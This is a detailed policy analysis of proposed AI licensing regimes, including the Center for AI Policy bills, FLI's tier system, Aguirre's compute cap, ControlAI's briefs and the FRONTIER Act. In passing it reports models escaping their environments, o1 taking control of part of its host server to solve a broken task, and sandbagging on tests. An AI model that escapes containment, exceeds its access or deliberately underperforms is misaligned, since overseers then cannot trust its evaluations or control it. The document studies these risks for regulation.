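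Three randomly chosen human judges, whom the bill calls "AI Judges", would decide each application within 60 days. The developer may not go ahead without a permit, so a late decision delays the model. A developer that loses can appeal to a fixed board and then to the courts, and thezvi objects that this gives companies several attempts to overturn a correct refusal. But if the agency made a definition or scoring rule stricter, a developer could get a court to weaken it only by providing clear and convincing evidence that weakening it would not pose major security risks, or that the agency had exceeded its authority.

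The penalties are less well designed, because a developer that expected a refusal would risk less by not applying. Training a model after the agency has refused a permit is a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison, while training without ever applying is only a misdemeanour.

Models with public weights would score badly. Their developers cannot trace them, shut them down or stop other people from modifying them, so thezvi counts failures on five of the eight original deployment factors. However, the bill forbids automatic decisions about open-source systems and directs the agency to weigh their benefits. Evidence about safeguards is almost worthless once anyone can remove them, so it is hard to see how an open Tier 3 model could qualify unless the agency set a very low pass mark.

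Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read, and complained in Reason magazine that it would regulate harmless systems such as weather forecasting. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, replied that the bill "explicitly exempts them". In thezvi's reading, weather forecasting is one of the listed uses that qualify for a fast-track form of less than two pages, which is a light burden but not quite an exemption.

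Chilson also objected to the emergency powers, under which the government could suspend permits, seize weights or order a general moratorium. These powers would let the government act on a model that turned out to be dangerous after receiving a permit. Green-Lowe answered that they would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. With that approval, according to thezvi, an emergency could last up to a year before Congress had to agree.

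### The rule for the highest tier

The bill gives the agency 12 months to define extremely high-concern systems and 30 months to write the requirements for deploying them. Between those deadlines, the agency could know which systems belonged in the top tier but have no special rule for releasing them, though the ordinary permits would presumably still apply.

The bill lists what the agency should consider when it writes those requirements:

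- whether the system's architecture is fundamentally safe
- whether there are mathematical proofs that the system is robustly aligned
- whether it is "inherently unable" to assist with weapons of mass destruction
- whether it is inherently unable to replicate itself autonomously
- whether it is inherently unable to speed up science or engineering enough to endanger national security

The last three are evidence of inability, which would be strange to require of the most dangerous systems. If the agency puts a model in the top tier because it can help with biological weapons, its developer can never show that it can't. thezvi similarly says that a system that passed these three tests would presumably be in the wrong tier. The requirement makes more sense if a model enters the tier for one ability, such as hacking, and the developer then has to show that it lacks the others.

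thezvi expects that no existing system could meet the other two considerations either, except perhaps through new methods of proof. He reads the whole section as a formal way of telling developers that beyond some point they may not build or release a system any time soon. That is a plausible forecast of what the agency would do, but the bill leaves the agency to write the prohibition, and a different administrator could write something milder.

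### The 2025 version

The Center replaced the bill a year later with the Responsible AI Act of 2025. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), the new version leaves most of the assessment to independent auditors. A developer of a frontier system would need an auditor to certify that it had sufficient safeguards against catastrophe. A federal office would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

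The developer of a clearly capable model can get a permit by providing evidence of its safeguards, and the auditor and the office decide whether those safeguards are good enough. The summary does not mention a level of danger at which the office must refuse a permit.

The 2025 version also exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. A developer that built a dangerous model for $900 million would therefore need no permit, whereas the 2024 bill would have required one for any system that had a dangerous capability and exceeded the initial compute threshold. In *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center called its proposal more ambitious than anything Congress was discussing, but also "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to protect humanity.

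### How autonomy, generality and intelligence set the tier

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) sorts systems by three properties rather than by lists of dangerous abilities. The properties' initials spell AGI, which normally stands for artificial general intelligence.

- **Autonomy** is strong if the system can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. Self-driving cars and trading bots have it, and GPT-4 does not.
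- **Generality** is strong if the system has a wide scope, does things its developer did not specifically train it to do, and can learn new tasks. GPT-4 has it. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, does not.
- **Intelligence** is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, or across a broad range of tasks if it is a general system. AlphaFold and OpenAI's o3 model have it, and GPT-4 does not.

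A system's tier is the number of these properties it has to a high degree. AlphaFold and GPT-4 each score one. The institute scored o3 at two because it was general and expert but not autonomous. A fourth tier depends only on computation.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, gives a slightly different version in the *Appendixes* to his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

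| Tier | Strong in | Before training | Before release: the institute | Before release: Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | None of the three | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT1 | One | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT2 | Two | Registration with a national authority | An assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level | A safety case showing the same, plus independent audits |
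| RT3 | All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Formal verification that the system meets required specifications | A safety case showing the same bound on risk, and that the system meets required specifications |
| RT4 | Over 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or 10²⁰ FLOP a second in operation | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

National authorities would have to approve a Tier 1, 2 or 3 system "wherever the system can be used". A company that sells access through its own servers could start in one country and seek approval in others later. But anyone can run a model with public weights anywhere, so its developer would in effect need every country's approval before releasing the weights.

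Tiers 2 and 3 require certain outcomes, and the developer must prove that its model achieves them. A clearly capable model in Tier 2 may be sold if its developer can show that safeguards or trustworthiness make the risk low enough. The authority decides what counts as low enough. The scheme therefore differs from that of ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to ban specified capabilities outright.

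Counting properties can give an odd result for a specialised system. A model that only designs pathogens, at expert level and under a person's direction, is strong in intelligence alone, so it belongs in Tier 1. The institute's standards would require audits of this model but set no limit on the risk the audits may find. An October 2023 table from the Future of Life Institute (2023) would have been stricter. It placed any system that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse in the second-highest of four levels, where the developer had to prove a numerical bound on the risk. Aguirre's version leaves room to treat the pathogen model more strictly, because its Tier 1 requirement varies with risk and use.

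In its June 2024 recommendations on the Senate's plans for AI, the Future of Life Institute proposed a ban on training models on the most dangerous dual-use biological research. It also wanted the most powerful systems, and any that could pose chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, to go through a government testing programme. The ban would help to preserve evidence of inability, since a model that was not trained on the research is less likely to reproduce it, although a strong enough model might work some of it out.

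### A model that gains autonomy

A general model that matches experts in most fields but acts only when a person prompts it belongs in Tier 2. Its developer registers it before training and must then submit a numerical risk assessment.

Say that the authority's limit is a yearly chance of major harm of one in 1,000. The developer expects 1,000 serious attempts at misuse a year. Its filters and account checks stop 99% of them, and each of the remaining ten has one chance in 100,000 of ending in major harm, because the attacker still has to do all the practical work. The yearly risk is about one in 10,000, so the authority approves the release. (These figures are invented, and neither document contains a limit.)

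The developer then writes software that lets the model plan and work for weeks without supervision. The weights are the same, but the system is now strong in all three properties and moves to Tier 3. The old calculation no longer holds, because the system can do much of the attacker's practical work. If each successful attempt now has one chance in 1,000 of ending in major harm, the yearly risk is about one in 100, ten times the limit. The calculation also leaves out harm the system might do without an attacker.

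The developer could improve its safeguards until the figure was below one in 1,000 again, but the institute's standards would still keep the system off the market. Tier 3 requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. The proof must cover cybersecurity, controllability, robustness to malicious use and an off-switch that nobody can remove, and must show that the system will never resist being turned off. In Aguirre's version the figure would still count, but the safety case would also have to show that the system met similar specifications, including alignment with human values.

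The developer has also missed the approval of its safety plan that Tier 3 requires before training, because it had only a duty to register when it trained the model. The institute's table has no rule for a system that changes tier after training. Aguirre's definition mostly avoids the problem, since he counts a system as strongly autonomous if it "can easily be made to perform" long tasks. If the new software was easy to write, the model was in Tier 3 all along. This definition is safer, but it would leave few expert-level general models in Tier 2, because developers can now easily turn most of them into agents.

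Under the Center's 2024 bill, the same developer would need a new training permit to add a feature that the original permit did not include. thezvi found it unclear whether software wrapped around a model counts as a feature. The agency would look at this developer's system again before the system started working on its own only if such software counts.

### Whether anyone can produce the numbers and the proofs

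The institute compares the Tier 2 requirement with the rules for nuclear power. It says government experts must approve a study that puts the annual risk of a meltdown below one in a million. Aguirre wants the same kind of evidence for AI. In *Engineering the future*, a later chapter of his essay, he writes that a guarantee "should be a number", together with a reason to believe it.

Testing alone cannot easily establish such a number. If a safeguard never fails in *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Supporting a claim of one in a million would therefore take about three million trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble what real attackers do.

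Engineers get around this by estimating how often each component fails and combining the figures. An AI developer could try this with filters, account checks and monitoring. If each misses one attack in ten and the failures are independent, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three, but if the same attacks defeat all three, one in ten gets through. The developer can't easily check which assumption about attackers is right, so its estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100.

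AIGI (2025), the AI governance group at Oxford, supports numerical estimates where modelling is possible, but warns that for some risks they come with "unacceptably large error bars". For those it recommends structured scenarios with a clear statement of how serious they are. An authority that followed this advice could not apply the Future of Life Institute's Tier 2 rule to every harm, because some developers could submit only a qualitative case.

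Companies' risk management is also some way short of what these tiers assume. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure what the companies had committed to on paper, so a company might score higher if a licence depended on it.

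The proof required in Tier 3 is further off. Aguirre acknowledges that formal verification currently works only for "quite short programs and simple properties". Somebody might prove that a small program controlling a model's power supply always obeys the off-switch. It would be much harder to prove that a neural network with billions of weights is robust to malicious use, partly because a proof covers only what its specification includes, and nobody has a mathematical definition of malicious use to include.

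The institute replies that AI will soon be able to write programs and proofs. A developer could then have an AI system write ordinary code that does the same job as a neural network, along with a proof that the code meets the specification, and release that code instead of the network, which nobody can verify. If this works, the verified code would get the licence, but the neural network that wrote it would still have no proof. The developer would presumably need to run that network internally, but the institute's table covers only training and deployment.

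Aguirre's safety case for Tier 3 is less demanding because he does not insist on formal proof for every specification, so an authority could perhaps approve a neural network under it. Under the institute's version, an authority could not have approved any general, expert and autonomous network with the methods available in 2025, which makes Tier 3 a ban for the time being rather than a very strict licence.

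Neither the institute nor Aguirre would see a temporary ban as a defect. The institute says that companies have produced "zero evidence" of having solved the control problem, and that other industries must show their products are safe before release. It believes that Tool AI, its name for AI that people can control with a level of assurance to match its tier, could deliver almost all the benefits. Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but argues that people can still have the benefits later, whereas a catastrophe may be irreversible. This argument depends on systems below Tier 3 being able to deliver the benefits, at least until somebody can prove that a Tier 3 system is controllable. It is fairly strong for protein folding, which AlphaFold has already done, and weaker for long research projects in which autonomy saves most of the labour.

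### Who decides that a model has moved up

Under the Center's 2024 bill, the developer runs monthly benchmarks, and an 80% score is enough to put a model in Tier 3. The agency must review the high-concern thresholds every year and correct any that are inadequate. thezvi points out that the agency has no duty to relax a threshold that has become unnecessary.

The institute's standards don't include a test for "strong" autonomy, generality or intelligence, or appoint an official to apply one. The developer would usually be the first to know that a system had changed, and would have an incentive to describe it as only moderately autonomous. AIGI recommends classifying systems at defined points throughout their lifecycle, which would at least give someone else a chance to check.

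Aguirre has a better answer, which relies on liability. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the same essay, he accepts that it is difficult to define AGI strictly. He proposes that anyone who built or ran a system strong in all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm it caused, and that executives could face personal and even criminal liability for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by qualifying for a safe harbour. This would require a safety case showing that the system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it was safe and controllable. An agency, or an auditor accredited by the agency, would have to approve the safety case.

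Any uncertainty about the tier would count against the developer, who must win approval for the claim that its system is not in the top tier. Evidence of inability would still be useful, since a developer could show that its system was passive "even under modest modification". Aguirre intends liability to apply while governments are still writing the licensing rules, and he thinks legislators could clarify it immediately.

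### The cap on computation

Tier 4 would prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, even if every test showed it to be harmless or the developer presented a safety case. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute had used the same threshold for a level at which developers could still get permission by proving to an international agency that the system was safe, but by 2025 it had removed that option.

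Under Aguirre's accounting rules, if a developer distils a model, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, the small model's total includes the computation that went into the large one. Suppose the large model used 9.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just under the cap, and the small one used another 2 × 10²⁵. The small model's total is 1.01 × 10²⁷, so the cap prohibits it, although the stronger model it learned from is legal. Without this rule, a developer could hide most of its computation in earlier models.

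The cap could also miss a dangerous model. Aguirre calls total computation a "very imperfect" proxy for capability and risk, and says that unless the cap is quite low, it is unlikely to prevent AGI strong enough to cause severe disruption. He wants it mainly as a barrier to superintelligence and leaves AGI to liability and the lower tiers. He argues that a prohibition should be defined as crisply as possible, and that governments can measure computation far more easily than ability. Only a handful of companies make the necessary chips, and the chips themselves could enforce the limit. A regulator might license computation in instalments, so that a model would stop running if the next one were withheld.

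He lists several drawbacks of the cap. As hardware gets faster, the rules would cover smaller and smaller clusters, and people would object to the surveillance. Better algorithms might force governments to lower the cap, or make computation largely irrelevant, in which case governments would need rules based on risk or capability. A government that adopted the cap would therefore still have to develop ways of judging capable models.

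An international agency, which Aguirre models on the International Atomic Energy Agency, could lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms. It could also raise the cap if it considered this "safe and advisable", and he suggests provable safety guarantees as the standard. A group of governments would apply this demanding standard to the whole industry, so a single developer could not apply for an exception, even with an excellent safety case.

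The cap could also be lifted for reasons unrelated to safety. In Aguirre's example of how it might begin, the United States asks companies to stop any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, and tells other countries that it may lift the pause if they refuse to do the same. American developers could then train larger models with no new evidence that these were safe. The institute responds to the worry about foreign competition by arguing that uncontrollable AGI threatens the country that builds it more than any adversary does. If that is right, other countries' refusal would be a poor reason for the United States to lift its pause.

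## A Narrow Path and ControlAI's licensing briefs

Aguirre's cap on computation would apply to every model that exceeded it, whatever the developer could prove. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, would combine licences with a short list of prohibitions. It published this proposal in October 2024 in *A Narrow Path*, a long plan for governments, and in 2025 condensed it into briefs of a few pages for legislators. In an explanation copied on the reference site Longterm Wiki, ControlAI says the campaign behind the briefs applies the plan's principles.

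One of the prohibitions directly affects clearly capable models. Nobody may build or release an AI system without a robust safety case, so whether this rule blocks such a model depends on what ControlAI would accept as a safety case. The rule's wording varies across ControlAI's documents, and the American brief states it backwards.

### Twenty years without superintelligence

The plan starts from the claim that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than people, and that building it would therefore risk human extinction. It has three phases:

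- Phase 0, Safety: governments pass laws and set up institutions that should stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years.
- Phase 1, Stability: international institutions keep those measures from collapsing because of rivalry between states or developers who ignore the rules.
- Phase 2, Flourishing: scientists learn to measure and predict machine intelligence, so that engineers can build very powerful AI that stays under human control.

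Andrea Miotti, who founded and directs ControlAI, called the figure of 20 years a forcing function in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Because they had written down a number, the drafters had to ask whether their measures would hold for that long, which is a harder test than whether each would help a little. He also thought that governments would need most of that time to build the institutions.

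Phase 0 prohibits four kinds of AI system: those that improve other AI systems, those that can break out of their environment, "unbounded" ones, and those that surpass people at tasks in general. Licences for large training runs support the last prohibition, because limiting computation roughly limits general ability. National regulators would enforce these rules and could stop a training run, withdraw a licence permanently, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

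The ban on AI improving AI drew the most criticism when the plan came out. ControlAI limited it to "found systems", which developers obtain by mathematical optimisation instead of writing the code by hand. In the online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI argued that this kept the burden low because the ban would not affect most software. A commenter answered that nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, are found systems. Miotti's example of what the ban should prevent is GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5. He accepted that help comes in degrees and that courts would have to settle the edge cases.

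This ban covers what people do with a model, so a developer could in principle comply without showing that the model is unable to speed up AI research, as long as nobody used it for that.

### Bounded and unbounded systems

Miotti admitted in the interview that "unbounded" was a slightly arcane word, and explained it by comparison with other kinds of engineering. A bridge designer calculates how many cars the bridge can carry before anyone builds it. AI developers train the model first and find out afterwards what it can do, and they may still be discovering new abilities a year later. A system is bounded if its developer can state before deployment what it will and will not be able to do under given conditions.

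His simplest example is a neural network that scans images for cancer. Its developer trained it only on such images and has not connected it to anything that runs code, so the developer can be confident that it will not hack other systems. AlphaFold is far more powerful, but it is also bounded because it produces only protein structures.

Miotti disagreed with the interviewer's suggestion that unbounded systems were simply general ones. He thought developers could in principle bound a general system, except perhaps full superintelligence, though nobody had done it yet. The rule covers only "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that a country considers dangerous or has made illegal, such as helping to develop biological weapons or reveal classified nuclear information.

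He left the method to developers, but gave two examples of proof that he would accept:

- The developer uses interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to demonstrate that the system will not generate the information.
- The developer guarantees that the training data contained no chemistry, and that the model has not worked out the chemistry from the rest of its data.

The guarantee about training data is evidence of inability, but unlike Goemans and colleagues' hacking template, it doesn't infer weakness from tests the model fails. Miotti's complaint about abilities that turn up a year later is an objection to that inference. He wants a reason, based on how the developer built the system, to believe the ability is absent. This standard is stricter than the usual one even for a weak model, and by his account no developer of a general system had met it in 2024.

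Leaving out data also works better for chemistry than for hacking, because most customers would still want a chatbot that knew no chemistry, but a model that had never seen code would lose one of its main commercial uses. *Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay on a related idea, describes the goal as a system that is capable enough in the dimensions people want to use and incapable enough in others. In cybersecurity these dimensions overlap, because defenders and attackers want the same skill.

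### Three licences

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* has three versions with the same title, one for Britain, one for the United States and one for any country with an AI safety institute. All three propose the same licences.

| Licence | Who needs it | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Present detailed plans for reducing risks, including how to shut down a system that poses unacceptable risk |
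| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres running at more than 10¹⁷ FLOP a second | Track hardware and check who the customers are |
| Application | Developers building applications on a licensed model | Show that changes to the model still comply with the rules, above all when they increase its capabilities |

The training threshold is a tenth of the one in S. 2938. The cluster of 100,000 chips that would take twelve days to reach the Senate bill's threshold would reach this one in about 28 hours.

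The compute threshold corresponds to only about 100 such chips. A data centre running at 10¹⁷ FLOP a second would need 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so a developer could not realistically use one unlicensed site to train a model that needed a training licence. In theory it could spread the work over 100 unlicensed operators just below the threshold and finish in about 12 days. Miotti expected slow connections between sites to make this inefficient, and wanted international monitoring and sanctions for developers who tried it anyway.

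The longer plan also limits the total computing power of each data centre so that governments can calculate a "breakout time", a term borrowed from nuclear arms control. To illustrate, if the limit were 10¹⁹ FLOP a second and a government prohibited runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer breaking the rules at one site would need more than three years to exceed the threshold, unless it smuggled in more chips.

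The training and compute licences impose process conditions. An applicant for a training licence submits a plan before the model exists, so the regulator has no test results. The plan should contain a shutdown procedure, but only for systems that pose "unacceptable levels of risk". The table of licences does not specify whether a model that turns out to be clearly capable is such a system, so the answer has to come from the prohibitions.

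The application licence comes later, when the model's abilities are known, but the regulator may never examine those abilities. In the British version, approval is automatic for applications with "no significant capability upgrades". This condition covers only what the application adds, not how dangerous the licensed model already is. A developer might first offer a hacking model to vetted defenders, then release a second product that offers the same model to everyone. The second product would have many more potential attackers among its users, but the regulator would have to approve it because it adds no new capability. Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, the same developer would have needed a new permit because the users had changed.

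ControlAI's American version is better on this point. Applicants must declare the purposes and sectors they will use the model for, and approval is automatic only if the new application is also "substantially similar" to an existing licence. A regulator could reasonably decide that selling to the public is not substantially similar to selling to vetted defenders. ControlAI added the declaration to stop a company from building a dangerous general-purpose model and seeking approval for one narrow use.

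Neither version makes clear whether removing a filter counts as a capability upgrade. Claude Opus 5.5 has the same weights with or without Anthropic's blocks, so a developer could argue that nothing had been upgraded, but a regulator that looked at the hacking results would see a very large upgrade.

### Whether a clearly capable model could have a safety case

The prohibitions apply to every AI system, including those trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and are the only outcome conditions in the briefs. The wording of the two prohibitions most relevant here varies.

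| Document | Safety cases | Breaking out |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, British brief | No system for which a robust case "cannot be made" | Systems "must not escape" or access outside networks |
| ControlAI, American brief | No system "unless a robust safety case cannot be made" | The same, to ensure that models pose no cybersecurity threat |
| ControlAI, general brief | No system without "robust arguments for why the AI won't use the capabilities of concern" | Systems "must not be able to escape" or access outside networks |

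On a strict reading, the safety case has to show that the model lacks the prohibited capability. ControlAI lists the rule under "prohibited capabilities", and Miotti describes a bounded system as one whose developer can state what it will not be able to do. The regulator would have to refuse a clearly capable model, whatever its developer argued about its filters or character.

The general brief, by contrast, seems to allow models that have dangerous capabilities. Its phrase "won't use the capabilities of concern" makes sense only if the AI might have those capabilities, because a developer who could show that they were absent would not need to argue about their use. Miotti's interpretability example is also about what a system will not generate. He also said that a company should remove a model's ability to break out "or constrain it", and that the model should not exist if the company could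 do neither. Constraining the ability would rely on safeguards, because the model would still have it.

ControlAI's international plans also support the looser reading. They include a laboratory called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, which could do more advanced work than private companies, under strict security. Miotti expected some of its products to resemble a more powerful AlphaFold, which would be controllable but could help a malicious user design new pathogens. He suggested that GUARD might release such a system only to the governments of participating countries. He was therefore willing to let a clearly capable model exist and have users, provided that access was tightly limited.

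The looser reading is better, at least for harms that people would cause with a model's help. ControlAI does not refuse a model merely because it has a capability of concern. But the test in the general brief is still hard to pass, because it depends on what "the AI" will do. The strongest evidence would be that the model is trustworthy, which Clymer and colleagues considered out of reach for advanced systems without new research. An output filter stops an exploit from reaching the customer only after the model has written it. A regulator could accept the filter because the rule's purpose is to keep AI "predictable and controllable", or reject it because the AI had used the capability. Refusals fit the wording better, but Astra still complied with some forbidden requests, and it would be a stretch to say that such a model "won't" do what is forbidden.

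None of the versions defines "robust". A board of experts would define the regulator's thresholds and the capabilities relevant to licensing, and could order the shutdown of a model or application. It would presumably also decide how strong a safety case had to be. On the reading test, the briefs therefore accept evidence other than incapacity for most dangerous capabilities, and let the regulator decide how much is required.

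The rule would also apply during development. A company that discovered halfway through a training run that its model could design a pathogen would need a robust argument before continuing. Taken literally, the rule requires a safety case from the first day of training, when the developer can only predict what the model will be able to do. Miotti thinks developers cannot currently make such predictions. A regulator who accepted both the rule and his view would have to stop all training of general systems until somebody found a way to bound their capabilities.

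All three versions prohibit any system that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, regardless of its safety case. But they qualify the rule on breaking out with the words "if the regulator deems the degree or scope unsafe by design", and they extend that rule to authorised outside access. A regulator could therefore allow or forbid professional testers to use a model on a client's network with the client's consent.

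The British wording, "must not escape", and the general wording, "must not be able to escape", have different consequences for a model with Astra's skills. A developer breaks the British rule when an agent gets out, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. It breaks the general rule by running a model that could get out, even if the model never tries. A good record of staying inside would then be irrelevant, and the developer would have to show that the environment was strong enough to hold the model. Testers would also have to decide what security to use in the test, a difficulty Altman left open in 2023.

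Miotti cited a small example from September 2024, involving a much weaker model, OpenAI's o1. OpenAI gave it a hacking exercise that was broken and could not be solved as intended. The model gained control of part of the system hosting the exercise, started a new copy of the exercise and solved it there. It never left the server, and people disagreed about whether it had broken out. Miotti concluded that outside inspectors should decide such cases, because the company has an interest in the answer.

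### The reversed sentence in the American brief

ControlAI's American brief would forbid anyone to build or release an AI system "unless a robust safety case cannot be made". As worded, this would ban only the systems for which a robust safety case can be made.

This is almost certainly a slip. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), its 14 March reply to a White House request for comments, repeats most of the American brief word for word, but this sentence has "can" in place of "cannot". The end of the sentence, about keeping AI predictable and controllable, also makes no sense with "cannot". The drafter seems to have mixed the British wording, "for which a robust safety case cannot be made", with the American "unless a robust safety case can be made", both of which are correct.

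A congressional office that copied the sentence into a bill would reverse the one rule that covers clearly capable models. The brief itself has no legal force, and the sentence would not mislead anyone for long.

The correct wordings also differ in a way that would matter in court. The British brief prohibits systems for which a case "cannot be made". A developer that had submitted nothing could argue that somebody might still write a good case, and the regulator would have to show that this was impossible. The general brief prohibits systems "for which there are no safety cases", so the lack of a submitted case is enough to stop the developer. The wording in the March letter lies between the two. When Miotti discussed models that break out, he wanted the burden of proof on the company, which fits the general brief best.

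The other differences are mostly institutional. In the British brief, the existing AI Security Institute becomes a regulator under the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology. The American regulator would be outside the Commerce Department, with commissioners from both parties and perhaps funding from industry fees. It could also set standards for cybersecurity, insider threats and reliability, which would help it judge whether a developer could prevent the theft of a dangerous model.

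ControlAI states the penalties most fully in the general brief. If a developer breaks the prohibitions, the regulator may revoke its licences, delete its AI systems and "even criminally pursue" it.

### What the red-teamers attacked

In June 2025 Apart Research, which runs short research competitions on AI safety, held one to find weaknesses in ControlAI's plan. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* reproduces the summary of one entry, in which Gideon Daniel Giftson T reviewed all six of the plan's Phase 0 policies. He found vague definitions that needed correcting and thought the policies on AI capabilities were technically unsound. He also called the licensing framework inequitable and found no planning for rare, unforeseen events.

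The criticism of the definitions also applies to the briefs, since a developer and a regulator could argue at length over what "robust", "capabilities of concern" and "general tasks" mean. ControlAI would leave some of these disputes to its board of experts. That is reasonable for a document of a few pages, but a developer applying for a licence would need to know the standard before spending billions on a training run.

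A reviewer of the entry singled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests, or its developer makes it do so. This can produce false evidence of inability. Sandbagging is less of a threat to a safety case based on what the training data contained, which is a good argument for Miotti's preference for explanations over test scores. But a model that can recognise a test can also behave well during it, so the "won't use" version of the rule is just as vulnerable.

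Giftson proposed a moratorium on developing general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up. ControlAI's rule would have nearly the same effect until a developer made a safety case for a general system, at which point that developer could go ahead. Giftson did not think the plan could guarantee 20 years without superintelligence, even with his changes.

A draft international agreement that a group of researchers published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP instead of relying on safety cases. That limit is a tenth of the level at which ControlAI would begin to require a licence. The researchers do not expect developers to solve alignment (making AI pursue the aims people intend) before they build superintelligence. They regard a halt as the only acceptable protection against an AI takeover, and want it to last until superintelligence can be developed safely.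 Developers could not apply to exceed the limit, even if their models were harmless or well guarded. Under ControlAI's scheme, a developer might get a licence if it persuaded the regulator that its model would not use its dangerous abilities.

Any compute threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Another participant in the sprint, who studied how the plan would work in China, imagined a laboratory training several models below the threshold, passing a basic audit and then merging them into a much stronger system. The participant also pointed out that some Chinese models were catching up with larger Western ones on far less computation, and that a model can improve a lot by using more computation to answer questions, which a training limit does not count.

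Miotti had answered part of this objection in October 2024. He called computation a good but imperfect proxy, and wanted regulators to test AI systems on the same tasks as people who do remote work. A system that outperformed the workers would count as having crossed the compute threshold, however little computation its developer had used. The briefs mention "general intelligence benchmarks" in passing, but the training licence has only the compute threshold. A test of remote work would catch a model that was good at most office work, but it could miss one that was excellent at hacking and mediocre at everything else. That model would still need a safety case, because the prohibitions apply below the threshold, but no licence application would bring it to the regulator's attention.

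The study of China also cast doubt on whether a regulator could judge safety cases independently. It described a regulator that gives way gradually, accepting an underreported training run and then a deliberately weak test result, while local officials protect a company that brings the region growth and prestige. Governments elsewhere could put the same pressure on their regulators, and a rule that depends on the word "robust" makes it easy for a regulator to give way quietly. The participant proposed relying less on independence and more on technical competence and outside verification, as China does in civil nuclear power, where international inspectors work alongside the national authorities.

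## Bills of 2026 that let the government object instead of requiring a licence

ControlAI would keep an AI system off the market until its developer had a robust safety case. Several bills and drafts written for Congress in 2026 would instead let a developer release a model without asking permission, and let the government stop it by showing that the model is dangerous enough.

The difference between requiring a licence and letting the government object matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose, using invented figures, that the law allows a yearly chance of catastrophe of up to one in 1,000, and the evidence about a new model fits any figure between one in 10,000 and one in 100. A licensing law would keep the model off the market because the developer cannot show that the risk is below the limit, while an objection law would let it go on sale because the government cannot show that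 the risk is above it. A weak model could be sold under either law, because evidence of its inability puts the risk far below the limit. With a clearly capable model, the evidence will often leave it uncertain whether the risk is above or below the limit, since nobody can yet measure precisely how often a set of safeguards fails.

An objection law also depends on the government finding out about the danger in time. A developer that needs no permission has less reason to bring the evidence to the agency than a licence applicant, who has to.

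### Who needs a licence under the FRONTIER Act

The most complete text of this kind is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, short for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated an earlier draft in June as the Great American AI Act. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), they introduced the bill on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party, and the House referred it to two committees.

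The bill does license the private firms that would assess the largest developers, which it calls independent verification organisations. A firm applies to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, shows that it is independent of the AI industry, and submits a plan with its benchmarks and methods. The Under Secretary must find the plan adequate to ensure that the models the firm assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A firm can lose its licence if models it has verified fall short of those levels, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

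Developers need no licence. Their duties depend on their size, measured over the previous three years:

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new model, including the results of their risk assessments, and tell the Under Secretary about serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **Large frontier developers** have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They must also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit of whether they followed it.
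- **Very large frontier developers** have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion. They must also hire a licensed assessor, which reports at least every six months. The assessment covers models that the company uses only internally.

Under the bill, a large developer must register before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. But the registration form covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the Under Secretary has no ground for rejecting a developer that fills it in and pays the fee.

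The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but may not lower them. As with S. 2938, an equally dangerous model trained with less computation would fall outside the bill and its power to suspend. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), calls the rulemaking authority "narrow".

### What an assessor's finding would change

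Under the bill's definition, mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This resembles the review Marcus asked for in 2023, and it lets a clearly capable model pass if it is useful enough.

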